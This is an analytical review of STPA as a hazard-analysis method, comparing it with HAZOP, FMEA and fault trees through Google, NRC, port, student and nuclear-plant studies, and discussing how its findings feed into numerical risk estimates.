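Google has published several figures for how long an analysis takes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give "engineer-weeks" for some of the company's most complex systems. For the road closures, Klein and colleagues' slides list "26 SWEh", apparently 26 hours of software engineers' time. They compare this with months of work if the flaw had been discovered in service, which is an estimate because the incident never happened.

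*STPA for Program Management* (2025) applies STPA to a programme for choosing staff training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over roughly four months, about 50 person-hours in total. The presenters considered the result accurate but "Not exhaustive".

These figures are far smaller than the 279 days of HAZOP meetings for the gas terminal and platforms in the North Sea, but the systems were far smaller too. The control structure for the road closures had only a handful of boxes. A typical one at Google has 10 to 15, according to Holthaus in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*.

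The hours also exclude the time it takes to become good at STPA. *STPA for Software Workshop* reports that Barroso, who helped present the road-closure case, has spent five years applying STPA and its companion method for analyzing accidents to dozens of Google's systems. Holthaus gives an unusually frank account of Google's attempts to train more people. Google taught its first class, of 40 people, in 2021. Engineers found the standard examples, such as the Mars Polar Lander, interesting but did not see how they related to software that controls no machinery. Google then held a two-day workshop on control structures alone. The seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

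Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, using one of its own systems as the example. Registration filled within days, but only about half of the registrants attended. Most attendees enjoyed the workshop but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since been recording short lessons with homework, so that engineers start applying STPA to their own systems while they learn.

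The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a more encouraging experience with STPA, though only in training. It expected power companies to start submitting STPAs of digital control systems and wanted to know whether its staff could learn to review them. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum held in August and September 2021. Fifty-nine people attended, from summer hires to engineers with more than 20 years' experience.

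In one seminar, each participant received a description of a real control system and looked for flaws alone. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight did the same for two more real nuclear systems. All three systems had flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed or considered only superficially, and that later caused trouble in service. The participants learned this only after they had finished. According to Thomas, every group found real flaws. Groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

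Course attendance was the best predictor of how well people learned, and professional background made little difference. The *STPA Handbook* warns that people with long experience of older methods may have the most trouble, but some of the best performers at the NRC were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment. In the surveys, all the participants agreed that STPA would give new insights into nuclear systems.

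The exercises are weaker evidence about STPA itself than about the teaching of it. No group analysed the same descriptions with FMEA, HAZOP or just careful reading, so we can't tell how many of the flaws new reviewers would have found without STPA. The original designers are not a fair comparison, because the organisers chose systems whose designers were known to have missed something. Thomas does not report how many flaws each group missed or how many false alarms it raised. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook, and so had a stake in the result.

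### What a regulator would need

The NRC's staff considered STPA a good complement to their existing reviews, especially for finding hazards that arise from maintenance and from interactions between systems, but they were much more cautious about letting a company rely on it.

Their caution concerned one kind of application. Nuclear plants often use design diversity, meaning that two systems built in different ways do the same safety job, so that one software fault is less likely to disable both. Suppose a company wants to leave out the second system and argues that this is safe because an STPA has identified every significant hazard. The staff who took part listed the reasons why they could not yet judge such a claim:

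- They had never used STPA on a case like this, and did not know how much the result depends on the skill of the analysts.
- The NRC had no guidance for reviewing such an application or for companies preparing one. It also had no criteria for deciding who is competent to carry out an STPA or check one, either at the company or among its suppliers.
- They had no consistent way to tell whether safety requirements were precise enough to derive tests from.
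- Designers and programmers might introduce new hazards after the analysis, and staff did not know how to confirm that further analysis would catch them.
- It was unclear what other evidence a company should provide. The staff believed that current methods of verification would not be adequate without design diversity.

The first two problems would arise with any unfamiliar method, and the staff sensibly proposed to address them by carrying out an STPA on a real project with an expert to coach them. The last problem is more fundamental, because however well the NRC's reviewers learned STPA, they could not confirm that the list of hazards was complete, and the second system protects the plant against hazards that nobody has listed.

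A report the next year by a member of the NRC's research staff showed how difficult the choice was. *Hazard Analysis* (Rebstock, 2022) found that STPA and methods derived from it were "becoming dominant in the industry" for complex digital systems. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, had already published guidance on using STPA, including a procedure called HAZCADS that connects it with risk estimates. Rebstock thought hazard analysis might well be the only way to get adequate assurance about any digital system that was more than trivially complex, but accepted that nobody can guarantee analysts have asked every question or answered each one correctly.

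Rebstock urged the NRC to start writing guidance for its reviewers immediately, because enough was known about how to do a good analysis to work out how to judge one. The report did not set or change NRC policy.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

Carmakers have two international standards that divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers those that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. This resembles the distinction between a deviation from intent and a flaw in the intent.

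An STPA does not start from this division. Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking, and one of the UCAs is that the computer brakes hard when nothing is in the way, so that the car behind may run into it. The analysts would look for every kind of explanation and could sort the results afterwards:

| Loss scenario | Does anything malfunction? | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged memory chip changes the measured distance to the car ahead | Yes | ISO 26262 |
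| A programming error makes the computer use the distance from the wrong sensor | Yes | ISO 26262 |
| The radar works to its specification, but the computer takes a metal sign above the road for a stopped car | No | ISO 21448 |
| The specification tells the computer to brake for any object in the lane, including a drifting plastic bag | No | ISO 21448 |

This is useful because separate teams often work to the two standards, and explaining a hazard may require both. For example, the radar might mistake more signs for cars because it is slightly out of alignment, though within permitted limits. A team looking for malfunctions would find none, and a team studying the intended function might assume the radar is perfectly aligned.

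STPA cannot replace either standard. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings, which STPA does not provide, determine how rigorous the development has to be. Under ISO 21448, developers also need evidence from tests that the function performs well enough on real roads, and STPA can only suggest what to test. Thomas lists a 2021 study that used STPA to create test scenarios for automated driving.

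Neither ISO standard fully explains how to carry out an STPA, so engineers wrote separate guidance. SAE International, an engineering society that publishes standards for vehicles and aircraft, released J3187 in February 2022. According to Thomas, J3187 contains teaching material and recommended practices for using STPA as part of a wider safety assessment. The task force, which had 74 members from 42 organisations, began with cars in mind but revised the draft to suit any industry that uses the method.

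Civil aviation was still developing its guidance on STPA when Thomas wrote the NRC report, and the NRC's staff wanted to learn from the experts working on it. Such guidance could help a regulator with some of the problems on the NRC's list, such as what a competent analysis should contain, but it would not settle whether a company with a competent analysis can do without a second, differently built system.

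## What side-by-side studies and repeat tests have found

The missile-defence, spacecraft and Google cases show that STPA can find real problems, but not whether a HAZOP of the same systems would have found them too. Answering that requires applying both methods to the same system and comparing the results. It also matters whether the same analysts would get the same results a second time, because if they wouldn't, a difference between the two methods may be mostly chance.

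### Driverless container carriers

In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a planned fleet of driverless container carriers at a port. Automated terminals have usually kept people and machines apart, but smaller ports cannot afford a separate area, so these carriers would share the roads with trucks, manually driven machines and workers on foot or on bicycles. One computer system runs the terminal's logistics, another sends each carrier its route a stretch at a time, and a third controls access to the area.

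Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP. The teams agreed beforehand on what the system included and how much detail to go into, then worked separately for about the same time. Everyone had several years' experience of traditional methods, but on the STPA team only the leader had used STPA before.

The teams found mostly similar scenarios, which Heikkilä and colleagues attribute to the prompts. Many dangers of driverless machines come from commands that arrive late or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for timing and order. For example, if a carrier received its next stretch of road before another carrier had left it, a HAZOP team could find the problem under "early" and an STPA team under "too early, too late or out of order". The HAZOP team found no extra guide words that suited autonomy better.

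The differences that Heikkilä and colleagues describe are largely the ones that theory predicts. STPA gave the analysts more help with conditions around the machine, with functions that are dangerous even when they work as designed, and with checking that a carrier had executed a command. Heikkilä and colleagues set out to judge, for each hazard, whether the other method would probably have missed it. Their assessment rests on the participants' experiences, and they publish neither the lists nor any counts. It is therefore unclear how many scenarios these differences produced, and "mostly similar" could mean an overlap of 95% or of 60%.

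The similar times are also hard to interpret. If both teams worked the same number of hours, the STPA took 50% more labour, because it had three people instead of two. And two researchers are a very small HAZOP team, so the result is weak evidence of what a port would get from a full HAZOP.

The STPA team found that drawing the control structure exposed gaps in the design, but that it was very difficult to draw without a detailed description of the system. This somewhat weakens the case for starting STPA with only a rough concept, although an analyst could treat each part that is hard to draw as a question for the designers. The team also found it hard to tell whether the finished diagram was complete.

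STPA's fixed wording made the results easier for an outsider to review, but it added work, and the amount of text sometimes hindered group work. Participants also had to learn several new concepts before they could contribute properly, whereas newcomers to HAZOP can usually follow the idea of a deviation and leave the rest to the leader.

Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that STPA complements HAZOP and might replace it, though they call for more research. It seems reasonable that STPA complements HAZOP. To support the idea that it might replace HAZOP, they would need to show what the HAZOP team found that the STPA team did not.

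### Other comparisons that include HAZOP

Heikkilä and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of the two methods in railways and the process industry, including two 2019 papers, one by Sultana and colleagues on transferring liquefied natural gas between ships and one by Yousefi and Rodríguez. Most of the earlier researchers found STPA useful, but Heikkilä and colleagues could not conclude from this work that either method is clearly better or that one can replace the other.

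*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) evaluates the four methods for a car's automatic emergency brake, using a model from research on why people adopt new technology. (FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in different activities can combine to cause trouble.) The model covers factors such as how useful people expect a tool to be and how much effort they expect it to take. This is useful to a company that has to persuade its engineers to use a method, but it doesn't measure how many hazards they would miss, and a method can be popular because it is easy. The paper also discusses combining the methods.

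The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared six methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants. They were HAZOP, STPA, fault trees, two forms of FMEA and a less common method called purpose graph analysis. EPRI later worked with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, on criteria for judging such methods. Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, list six. A method should:

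- describe the plant as a whole
- set priorities among the risks in that description
- identify new ways for digital components to fail
- describe the new interactions that digital designs make possible
- show how those failures and interactions affect the system
- make the relationships between digital and other equipment visible.

The researchers concluded that no existing method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems and their consequences. STPA and fault trees each did well against the criteria, and the two combined did better.

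This is a judgement about what the methods are designed to do, and it depends on the criteria chosen. STPA does not rank risks, so it was bound to do worse on the second criterion however many hazards it revealed. A company that already had a way of setting priorities might reasonably ignore that criterion. The conclusion is a good reason to combine methods, but it does not show which one misses the fewest hazards.

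EPRI also ran a test that could have provided more direct evidence. It was a blind study of high-pressure coolant injection, a system that pumps water into a nuclear reactor that is losing coolant, and it tested which of several methods could identify an accident. Blind studies are useful because analysts who do not know what happened cannot work backwards from it, as they can in most published examples. Thomas's slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, list the study but give no result.

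Even with a result, one accident would be a narrow test. Each method would either find the hazard or miss it, and the outcome would depend heavily on which accident was chosen. An accident caused by a badly timed command would favour STPA, while one caused by a blocked or contaminated pipe would probably favour HAZOP.

### An experiment with students

The studies that compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA did not test HAZOP, so they can't show whether HAZOP or STPA is better. One of these studies is still useful because it was much better designed than most studies comparing STPA with HAZOP.

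Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. On each system, each group used a different method. One group used each method first, another used it second and the third used it last, so no method benefited more than the others from the students' practice.

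Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method. It then had two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The students did not know what Abdulkhaleq and Wagner expected to find. These are the averages for the three systems:

| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
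| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the things to be found that somebody found. Here it seems to mean each method's share of all the requirements the students wrote, because the three figures add up to 100%. If Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had merged the lists and removed duplicates, any requirement found with two methods would have counted towards both, and the total would have been higher. The duplicates are probably still there, unless the three groups never wrote the same requirement for the same system, which is hard to believe. The row shows that the students wrote about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but not that they found 44% of what mattered.

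The second row is more revealing because it shows the variety of types, such as missing inputs, wrong outputs and missing feedback. STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller here. The types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have given STPA a slight advantage.

STPA's higher number of requirements and longer completion time were both statistically significant differences, but the 21 students worked in groups and produced only nine reports, three for each method. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time, or finished sooner with more practice. In the questionnaires, the students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, even though STPA took the longest.

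An experiment with beginners can show how quickly people learn a method, but it is a poor guide to what experts can do with it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals. They also measured how many requirements the students wrote, but a long list can contain requirements that are wrong or unimportant.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found instead that the two methods gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, then compared the findings with those of a 2014 STPA of the same system.

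One likely reason is that Sulaman and colleagues went beyond a traditional FMEA of broken parts. They included a software version of the method and looked for programming defects, faults where components connect, and timing problems. In one of their examples, the car brakes when it shouldn't because of a defect in the program that calculates brake pressure. Analysts who use FMEA this way can find many of the problems that critics say it misses. A reader may therefore learn more from what the analysts looked for than from the name of the method.

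### Repeatability and validity

A method is repeatable if using it again on the same system gives much the same results. Researchers can test whether one analyst gets similar results twice (intra-rater reliability) or whether different analysts get similar results (inter-rater reliability). A method is valid to the extent that its results are right, which researchers have to judge against some reference, such as a list drawn up by experts.

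A percentage for repeatability means little unless the researcher explains how they calculated it. Suppose an analyst lists 30 hazards for the small reactor in March and 30 in September, with 18 on both lists. Repeatability is 60% as a share of the March hazards, but 43% as a share of the 42 different hazards across the two lists. Either figure is a fair description.

Suppose that experts have prepared a reference list of 40 hazards, and that 20 of the 30 hazards the analyst listed in March match it. In the terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, the analyst has 20 hits, 20 misses and 10 false alarms. A second analyst lists 60 hazards, of which 24 are hits and 36 are false alarms. Counting entries alone would score the second analyst twice as high as the first, even though the second had only four more hits and raised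 26 more false alarms.

A repeatable method is not necessarily valid. If the drawings leave out the hand valve in the cooling-water line, an analyst may miss it every time. The reference list can also be wrong. If an analyst finds a real hazard that none of the experts thought of, the test would penalise it as a false alarm.

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, which treat a system as a network of connected tasks, people or information. Three groups of participants carried out analyses on two occasions. The researchers then used signal detection theory to measure how consistent participants' results were between the two occasions and how closely the results matched a reference.

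The participants who used STPA identified the most risks. But reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and Hulme and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods. The methods may not be equally good, since a test can easily miss a modest difference, but the results show that a method can identify more risks without being clearly more accurate.

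The weak repeatability matters to anyone who relies on a single analysis. Hulme and colleagues compared analyses by the same person, and two different analysts would probably agree even less, because they also differ in training and experience. A regulator who received one STPA of a control system could ask another team to repeat part of it and see how much the results differ. Thomas designed the newer procedure for writing loss scenarios partly to make the results depend less on the analyst, and a repeat test of this kind would show whether it does.

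The figures for HAZOP come from studies with other aims. The two British defence contractors' lists had 39% of their distinct hazards in common halfway through the project and 76% at the end, but the contractors were designing different equipment and did not rely on HAZOP alone. Suokas tested HAZOP's validity by comparing it with accident reports. Neither study used the same scale as Hulme and colleagues, so the figures don't show that HAZOP is more dependable than STPA.

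### What can distort a comparison

**Differences between teams** can easily hide a difference between methods. Suppose HAZOP and STPA are equally good, and teams using either method find 65% of the hazards on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between teams. About two-thirds of the teams would then find between 50% and 80%. If a researcher compares one HAZOP team with one STPA team, their scores will differ by more than ten points about 64% of the time because of who was on each team. A comparison like the one in the Finnish port study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people, however carefully the researchers carry it out.

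Learning creates a similar problem, because whoever analyses a system second may know what the first analysts found. The fault tree for the Japanese HTV spacecraft came before the STPA, while the STPA of the car's collision-avoidance system came before the FMEA. Knowledge of the earlier results may help explain why the later method did well both times, matching the earlier findings in one case and adding to them in the other. The students in Stuttgart avoided the most direct form of this problem because no group analysed the same system twice.

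Many comparisons also involve people with an interest in the result. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared it with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process for safety assessment. They reported that STPA revealed hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson's knowledge of STPA was an advantage, because a fair test requires the method to be applied well, but it also makes it hard to know how much of the difference an ordinary team would reproduce. Even the Stuttgart experiment was not entirely neutral. Its three pilot participants already knew STPA well, one was developing software for it, and their comments shaped the students' instructions.

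It is hard to compare the number of findings from each method because a HAZOP worksheet lists deviations and causes, while an STPA lists unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and nobody has a natural way to convert one into the other. One HAZOP row, "cooling water: no flow", could correspond to three or four STPA scenarios, so an analyst who split scenarios finely would appear to have found more.

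In a study by Williams and Clark, how much STPA added depended heavily on what was counted. They analysed a small laboratory rig in which a pump and a valve control the water in a cooling tank. An ordinary fault tree for the tank draining contained seven basic events. Adding unsafe control actions from an STPA raised that to 30, about four times as many. The number of combinations of events that could drain the tank rose from 12 to 176, almost 15 times as many. Combinations grew faster because most of them pair something wrong with the valve and something wrong with the pump, so extra causes on both sides multiply.

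Of the 176 combinations, 96 consist only of unsafe commands. (Williams and Clark also give this figure as 120, but only 96 fits their total.) The most useful finding is that in 18 combinations, all the commands come from a single device, either the operator's interface or a network switch. An engineer who looked only at the original tree would have thought that draining the tank took two separate equipment failures. Discovering that one compromised device could do it matters more than dozens of routine additions, but it would add little to a count.

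Researchers who combine the findings of all the methods and use the total as a reference cannot detect hazards that every method missed. They may also credit a method for entries that are not real hazards.

A better trial would use several systems with design flaws that came to light only in service, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in its STPA workshops. The organisers would randomly assign teams to HAZOP or STPA and give them the same documents and number of hours. People who did not know which method a team had used would then judge its findings, including the false alarms. The known flaws would give these judges some right answers to check against, but would not include flaws that no one had discovered.

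It would also take a lot of people. If team scores vary as much as in the example above, the organisers would need about 36 teams for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. With five people in each team, the two methods would need 360 engineers in total. About ten teams for each method would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points. The organisers could use fewer teams if every team used both methods on different systems, as in Stuttgart, because each team's skill would then affect both results. A large company or a regulator could afford the smaller trial, and it would probably be more useful than ten more case studies with one team each.

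### Has STPA always found more?

Heikkilä and colleagues report that the *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, claims that every comparison with traditional methods, including HAZOP, has shown that STPA identifies all the causal scenarios the other methods found and many more. The handbook also claims that STPA takes fewer resources. They point out that it gives no direct references for either claim. The earlier *STPA Primer*, which called STPA's findings a superset of the others, did promise supporting data from projects and experiments.

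Some comparisons do fit the claim, including the one on the HTV. More recently, analysts tried STPA on the backup cooling system for the refuelling pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear power plant. With this one method, they identified all the hazard scenarios that earlier analysts had found with several, including FMEA and an analysis of human errors. This result is useful, but the analysts could check their work against the existing risk model, and the comparison did not show how STPA would do against a new HAZOP.

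The Stuttgart experiment fits the claim poorly. Students using STPA covered 70% of the types of requirement. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define the total as the types that the methods addressed between them, so if they counted it separately for each system, fault trees or FMEA must have revealed some types that STPA did not. A defender of the handbook could reply that the students were beginners who had little time. That is a fair defence of STPA, but the claim could then no longer include the word "every". The defence also makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can explain an unfavourable result by saying the analysts did the STPA badly.

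Weak repeatability is a more general problem for the claim that STPA finds everything a HAZOP would. If repeated STPAs of the same system produce noticeably different findings, at least one of them missed something the method could have found. That analysis may also have missed something a HAZOP team would find. The claim could hold at most for an ideal STPA, but a company has to rely on the one its own people carry out.

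The port study does not show whether the claim holds for HAZOP. Heikkilä and colleagues describe no scenario that only the HAZOP team found, but they do not say that there were none.

The claim about resources has less support. The students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA and 32% longer than with fault trees, and the port researchers reported similar times for STPA and HAZOP. Experienced analysts might be quicker. STPA could also save money overall if it reveals a problem while the design is still cheap to change. To show that, researchers would have to follow projects through to operation and count both the hours spent on analysis and the cost of later changes.

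## Turning findings into numerical risk estimates

After finishing a HAZOP or STPA, a team may still have to show that a toxic release is rarer than some limit, or choose between two improvements when the company can pay for only one. Both tasks require some idea of how often things go wrong. Engineers can often estimate this for a worn pump or a stuck valve, but rarely for a dangerous software command.

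### From a HAZOP row to a frequency

Chemical companies often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts take a serious consequence and one of its causes from the HAZOP worksheet, and estimate how often the cause occurs. For each safeguard in the same row, they estimate the probability that it fails when needed. They multiply these numbers to estimate how often the consequence would occur, then compare the result with the company's target.

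A safeguard counts only if it can prevent the consequence by itself and works independently of the cause and the other safeguards. On the small reactor, the relief valve does not count because opening it causes the release. The operator's stop command does not count either if the fault is in the computer that carries it.

### Illustration: losing the cooling water

Suppose the reactor loses its cooling water during a reaction once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The designers have added two independent safeguards. One is an alarm that prompts the operator to start a standby pump, and it fails one time in ten. The other is an automatic trip that injects a chemical to stop the reaction, and it fails one time in a hundred. All these numbers are invented. The release then happens

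0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the target is 10⁻⁵, this is ten times too often. The company could close the gap with a third independent safeguard that fails one time in ten, or by making the loss of water ten times rarer. If the target covers releases from every cause, the company needs to do even better, because it has to add the other causes' frequencies to this one.

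Now suppose the alarm and the trip run on the same controller, so that a fault in one program can disable both.

| Arrangement | Releases per year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| Shared program causes half of the trip's failures | About 0.00055 | 55 times |
| Shared program causes all of the trip's failures | 0.001 | 100 times |
| Same program also controls the water valve, and one loss of water in ten comes from a fault that disables both safeguards | About 0.01 | 1,000 times |

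In each of the first three rows, the alarm fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred, so engineers who tested them separately would not notice the difference between the rows.

Analysts often allow for shared failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant copies. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the NRC published in June 2026, collects several values. EPRI proposes 0.05 for digital equipment if engineers have first shown that they dealt with design errors properly. For identical copies of a program, analysts often use 1.0. If each of two copies fails once in 100 demands, they fail together about once in 1,700 demands with a beta factor of 0.05 and once in 100 with 1.0. The higher value seems right for a programming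 error, because every copy contains the same error and will normally receive much the same inputs.

### Why an unsafe control action rarely has a defensible frequency

In UCA-1, the computer opens the catalyst valve when cooling water is not flowing. The frequency of UCA-1 depends on how often the water is missing when the program reaches that step, and on how often the program then opens the valve. Pump records may provide the first number, but the second depends on the program. In the power-cut scenario (S-1), the computer restarts with an old record that water is flowing, so it opens the valve every time. Designers who know this will correct the program instead of entering a probability of 1 in a risk model. If they don't know, records of other programs won't help them much to estimate the probability, and failure-free testing can rule out only fairly high failure rates.

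A UCA also includes scenarios that nobody has thought of. Adding up the frequencies of the known ones therefore gives a minimum.

The NRC's report, drawing on a 2024 EPRI paper, describes a disagreement about whether the probability of a design error can be estimated. Engineers generally agree that nobody can quantify it, and that generic data are inappropriate because each error is specific to a particular design. Risk analysts are more willing to estimate it from data, models or expert judgement. For example, one study put the probability of software failure in a reactor trip system at 1.87 × 10⁻⁴, although nobody can estimate the failure probability of new software anywhere near that precisely.

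Leveson opposes assigning such numbers. Software can give a dangerous command while working exactly as specified, so its failure rate would not measure the likelihood of that command even if the rate were known. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson also criticises probabilistic risk assessments for assuming that events are independent when they are not, and for neglecting design errors and management decisions. The safeguards at Bhopal illustrate both problems. An analyst who must put a number on every event may enter a guess, which then looks as reliable as the pump data next to it. Leaving the event out is no better, because it treats the event's probability as zero. Leveson wants designers to eliminate or control the unsafe command without waiting for an estimate of its likelihood.

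### What risk analysts reply

Risk analysts who accept much of this may still want numbers. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) argues that accident frequency is often less interesting than importance measures, which show how much each component contributes to the total risk. The owner of an existing plant probably cannot fix every scenario STPA finds, and STPA has no built-in way to rank them. With importance measures, the owner of an old nuclear plant can spend a limited safety budget where it reduces risk most.

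Analysts can sometimes compare two options without knowing the uncertain number precisely. Suppose the reactor's owner can afford either to halve how often the cooling water fails or to give the alarm its own controller. With the figures in the illustration, the separate controller is better if the shared program disables both safeguards more than about once in 900 demands. The engineers only have to decide whether the program's failure rate is above or below that threshold, and about 2,700 simulated demands without a failure would be good evidence that it is below.

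Leveson's objection seems right when applied to a claim that the reactor will release its contents less than once in 100,000 years, because one missing scenario could make the claim badly wrong. It is less convincing when applied to a comparison whose result stays the same over a wide range of guesses.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) reports that American nuclear plants reduced their core damage frequency by an average factor of ten between 1992 and 2020. The institute, the industry's trade association, attributes this to using risk estimates to set priorities. But core damage is so rare that analysts have to calculate its frequency with risk models, so the improvement is not independent evidence that the models are right.

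### HAZCADS: unsafe commands in a fault tree

Analysts can put unsafe commands into a fault tree without giving them probabilities. Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to do this, called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems), in research that EPRI sponsored. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe six steps:

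1. Gather information about the plant, the digital system and known hazards.
2. Draw a control structure that combines the piping diagram with the layout of the computer network.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Build an ordinary fault tree. The analysts can do this at the same time as steps 2 and 3.
5. Insert the UCAs into the fault tree as "undeveloped events", meaning events whose causes the analysts have not yet traced.
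6. Work out which combinations of events would cause the unwanted event at the top of the tree, and sort them by type.

Their example is a notional main feedwater system, which supplies water to two steam generators that carry heat away from a reactor. One steam generator is enough to protect the reactor, so the unwanted event is losing both. The ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations of failures. With the UCAs, there were 256:

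| Events in the combination | Number |
|---|---|
| Equipment failures only | 36 |
| Equipment failures and UCAs | 120 |
| UCAs only | 100 |

These totals would result if any one of six equipment failures or ten UCAs could disable each steam generator. There would then be 16 ways to lose each generator and 16 × 16 = 256 ways to lose both. The 220 new combinations would come from only 20 new events, ten UCAs for each generator.

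Williams and Clark categorised the combinations without giving them probabilities. The 100 combinations of UCAs might therefore be more or less likely than the 36 combinations of equipment failures. Two UCAs in one combination may also be less independent than they look, because a single programming error or attacker could cause both. To find out, the analysts would have to investigate why each UCA might occur. They would do this in STPA's fourth step, which this version of HAZCADS omits.

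Eight of the system's 18 digital components did not appear in any combination. Williams and Clark suggest concentrating limited security resources on the other ten. This is reasonable for the loss of feedwater, but one of the eight might contribute to a different accident. A component could also look harmless because the analysts overlooked one of its commands.

### Comparing STPA with an existing risk model at Loviisa

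The Loviisa study is a useful test of whether STPA helps people who already maintain a PRA. If normal cooling fails, the Finnish plant's backup cooling system pumps water into the fuel pool to replace what boils away. It has no automatic control, so operators have to set up the water supply and start the pump themselves.

The existing risk model is a fault tree. It includes four operator errors, along with equipment failures from an FMEA that lists 40 ways 27 components can fail. Koivisto's STPA covered all of these.

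The STPA gave more detail about the operators than the risk model, in which one event with a single probability covers both failing to recognise that the system is needed and failing to operate it. In one STPA scenario, the operator cannot reach the valves because of flooding or radiation. In another, the operator follows the wrong procedure and connects the pump to an empty tank. In a third, the operator connects the water correctly, but air in the pipe destroys the pump because nobody can reach the valve that would let the air out.

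Each of these problems needs a different remedy, so the extra detail would be useful to someone improving the plant. To use it in the PRA, however, the analysts would need a probability for each scenario, and splitting one rough estimate into several does not supply the missing data. Koivisto suggests that the scenarios could still help specialists estimate human errors, which are a major source of uncertainty in Loviisa's results. But the plant's analysts have kept that part of the model simple so that it is easy to maintain.

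Koivisto concludes that STPA's benefits for the PRA did not justify the extra work, and that FMEA is probably more efficient for finding single component failures. That seems fair for this system, but because it is operated by hand, there was little opportunity to use STPA's strengths. Koivisto expects STPA to be more useful as nuclear plants come to rely more on software.

### NEI 20-07: setting a target without a software failure rate

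NEI 20-07, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposes a way to combine STPA with risk targets. It deals with common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several things at once, such as every redundant channel of a safety system. The traditional protection is a second system of a different design. The institute argues that a second system adds cost and complexity and does not deal with every source of common-cause failure, so companies should use one only where an analysis supports it.

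The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing CCF in High Safety Significant Safety-related DI&C Systems* (2021), a set of slides, gives the clearest outline of the original procedure:

1. The analysts carry out the first three steps of an STPA.
2. They assume that the whole digital system fails, and use the plant's PRA to calculate how much the risk rises. The size of the increase determines which of four bands, A to D, the system belongs to, and so how much risk reduction it needs.
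3. They write loss scenarios and choose "control methods" to prevent or limit each one. These can be technical features, procedures or administrative rules.
4. They score each method by its type and by how well it can prevent, detect or recover from the problem. If the total is too low for the band, they strengthen the protection.

In the second step, the analysts use the rest of the plant's risk model to calculate how much a software failure would matter, so they don't need to estimate how often the software fails. This is a sensible way to decide how much effort to put into a system.

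The scores are harder to defend because the formula behind them, borrowed from information theory, puts the analysts' judgements on a common scale but does not show that a higher score means fewer accidents. The calculation in the second step could also miss the worst case. If "fails" means only that the system does nothing, the analysts will not count the harm from a dangerous command at the wrong moment, which is the kind of problem STPA is good at finding. In 2021, NRC staff asked how the calculation would treat functions missing from the PRA, and whether it would include several functions failing together.

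The 2023 draft turned the procedure into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. It relies on HAZCADS, which by then also set risk reduction targets, and on another EPRI method, DRAM (Digital Reliability Analysis Methodology), to find the causes of unsafe commands and choose protection against them. The institute claims that HAZCADS effectively identifies the "most likely and credible" common-cause failures. This gives STPA a bigger role than the NRC staff who trained in it in 2021 favoured, since they saw it as a complement to existing reviews.

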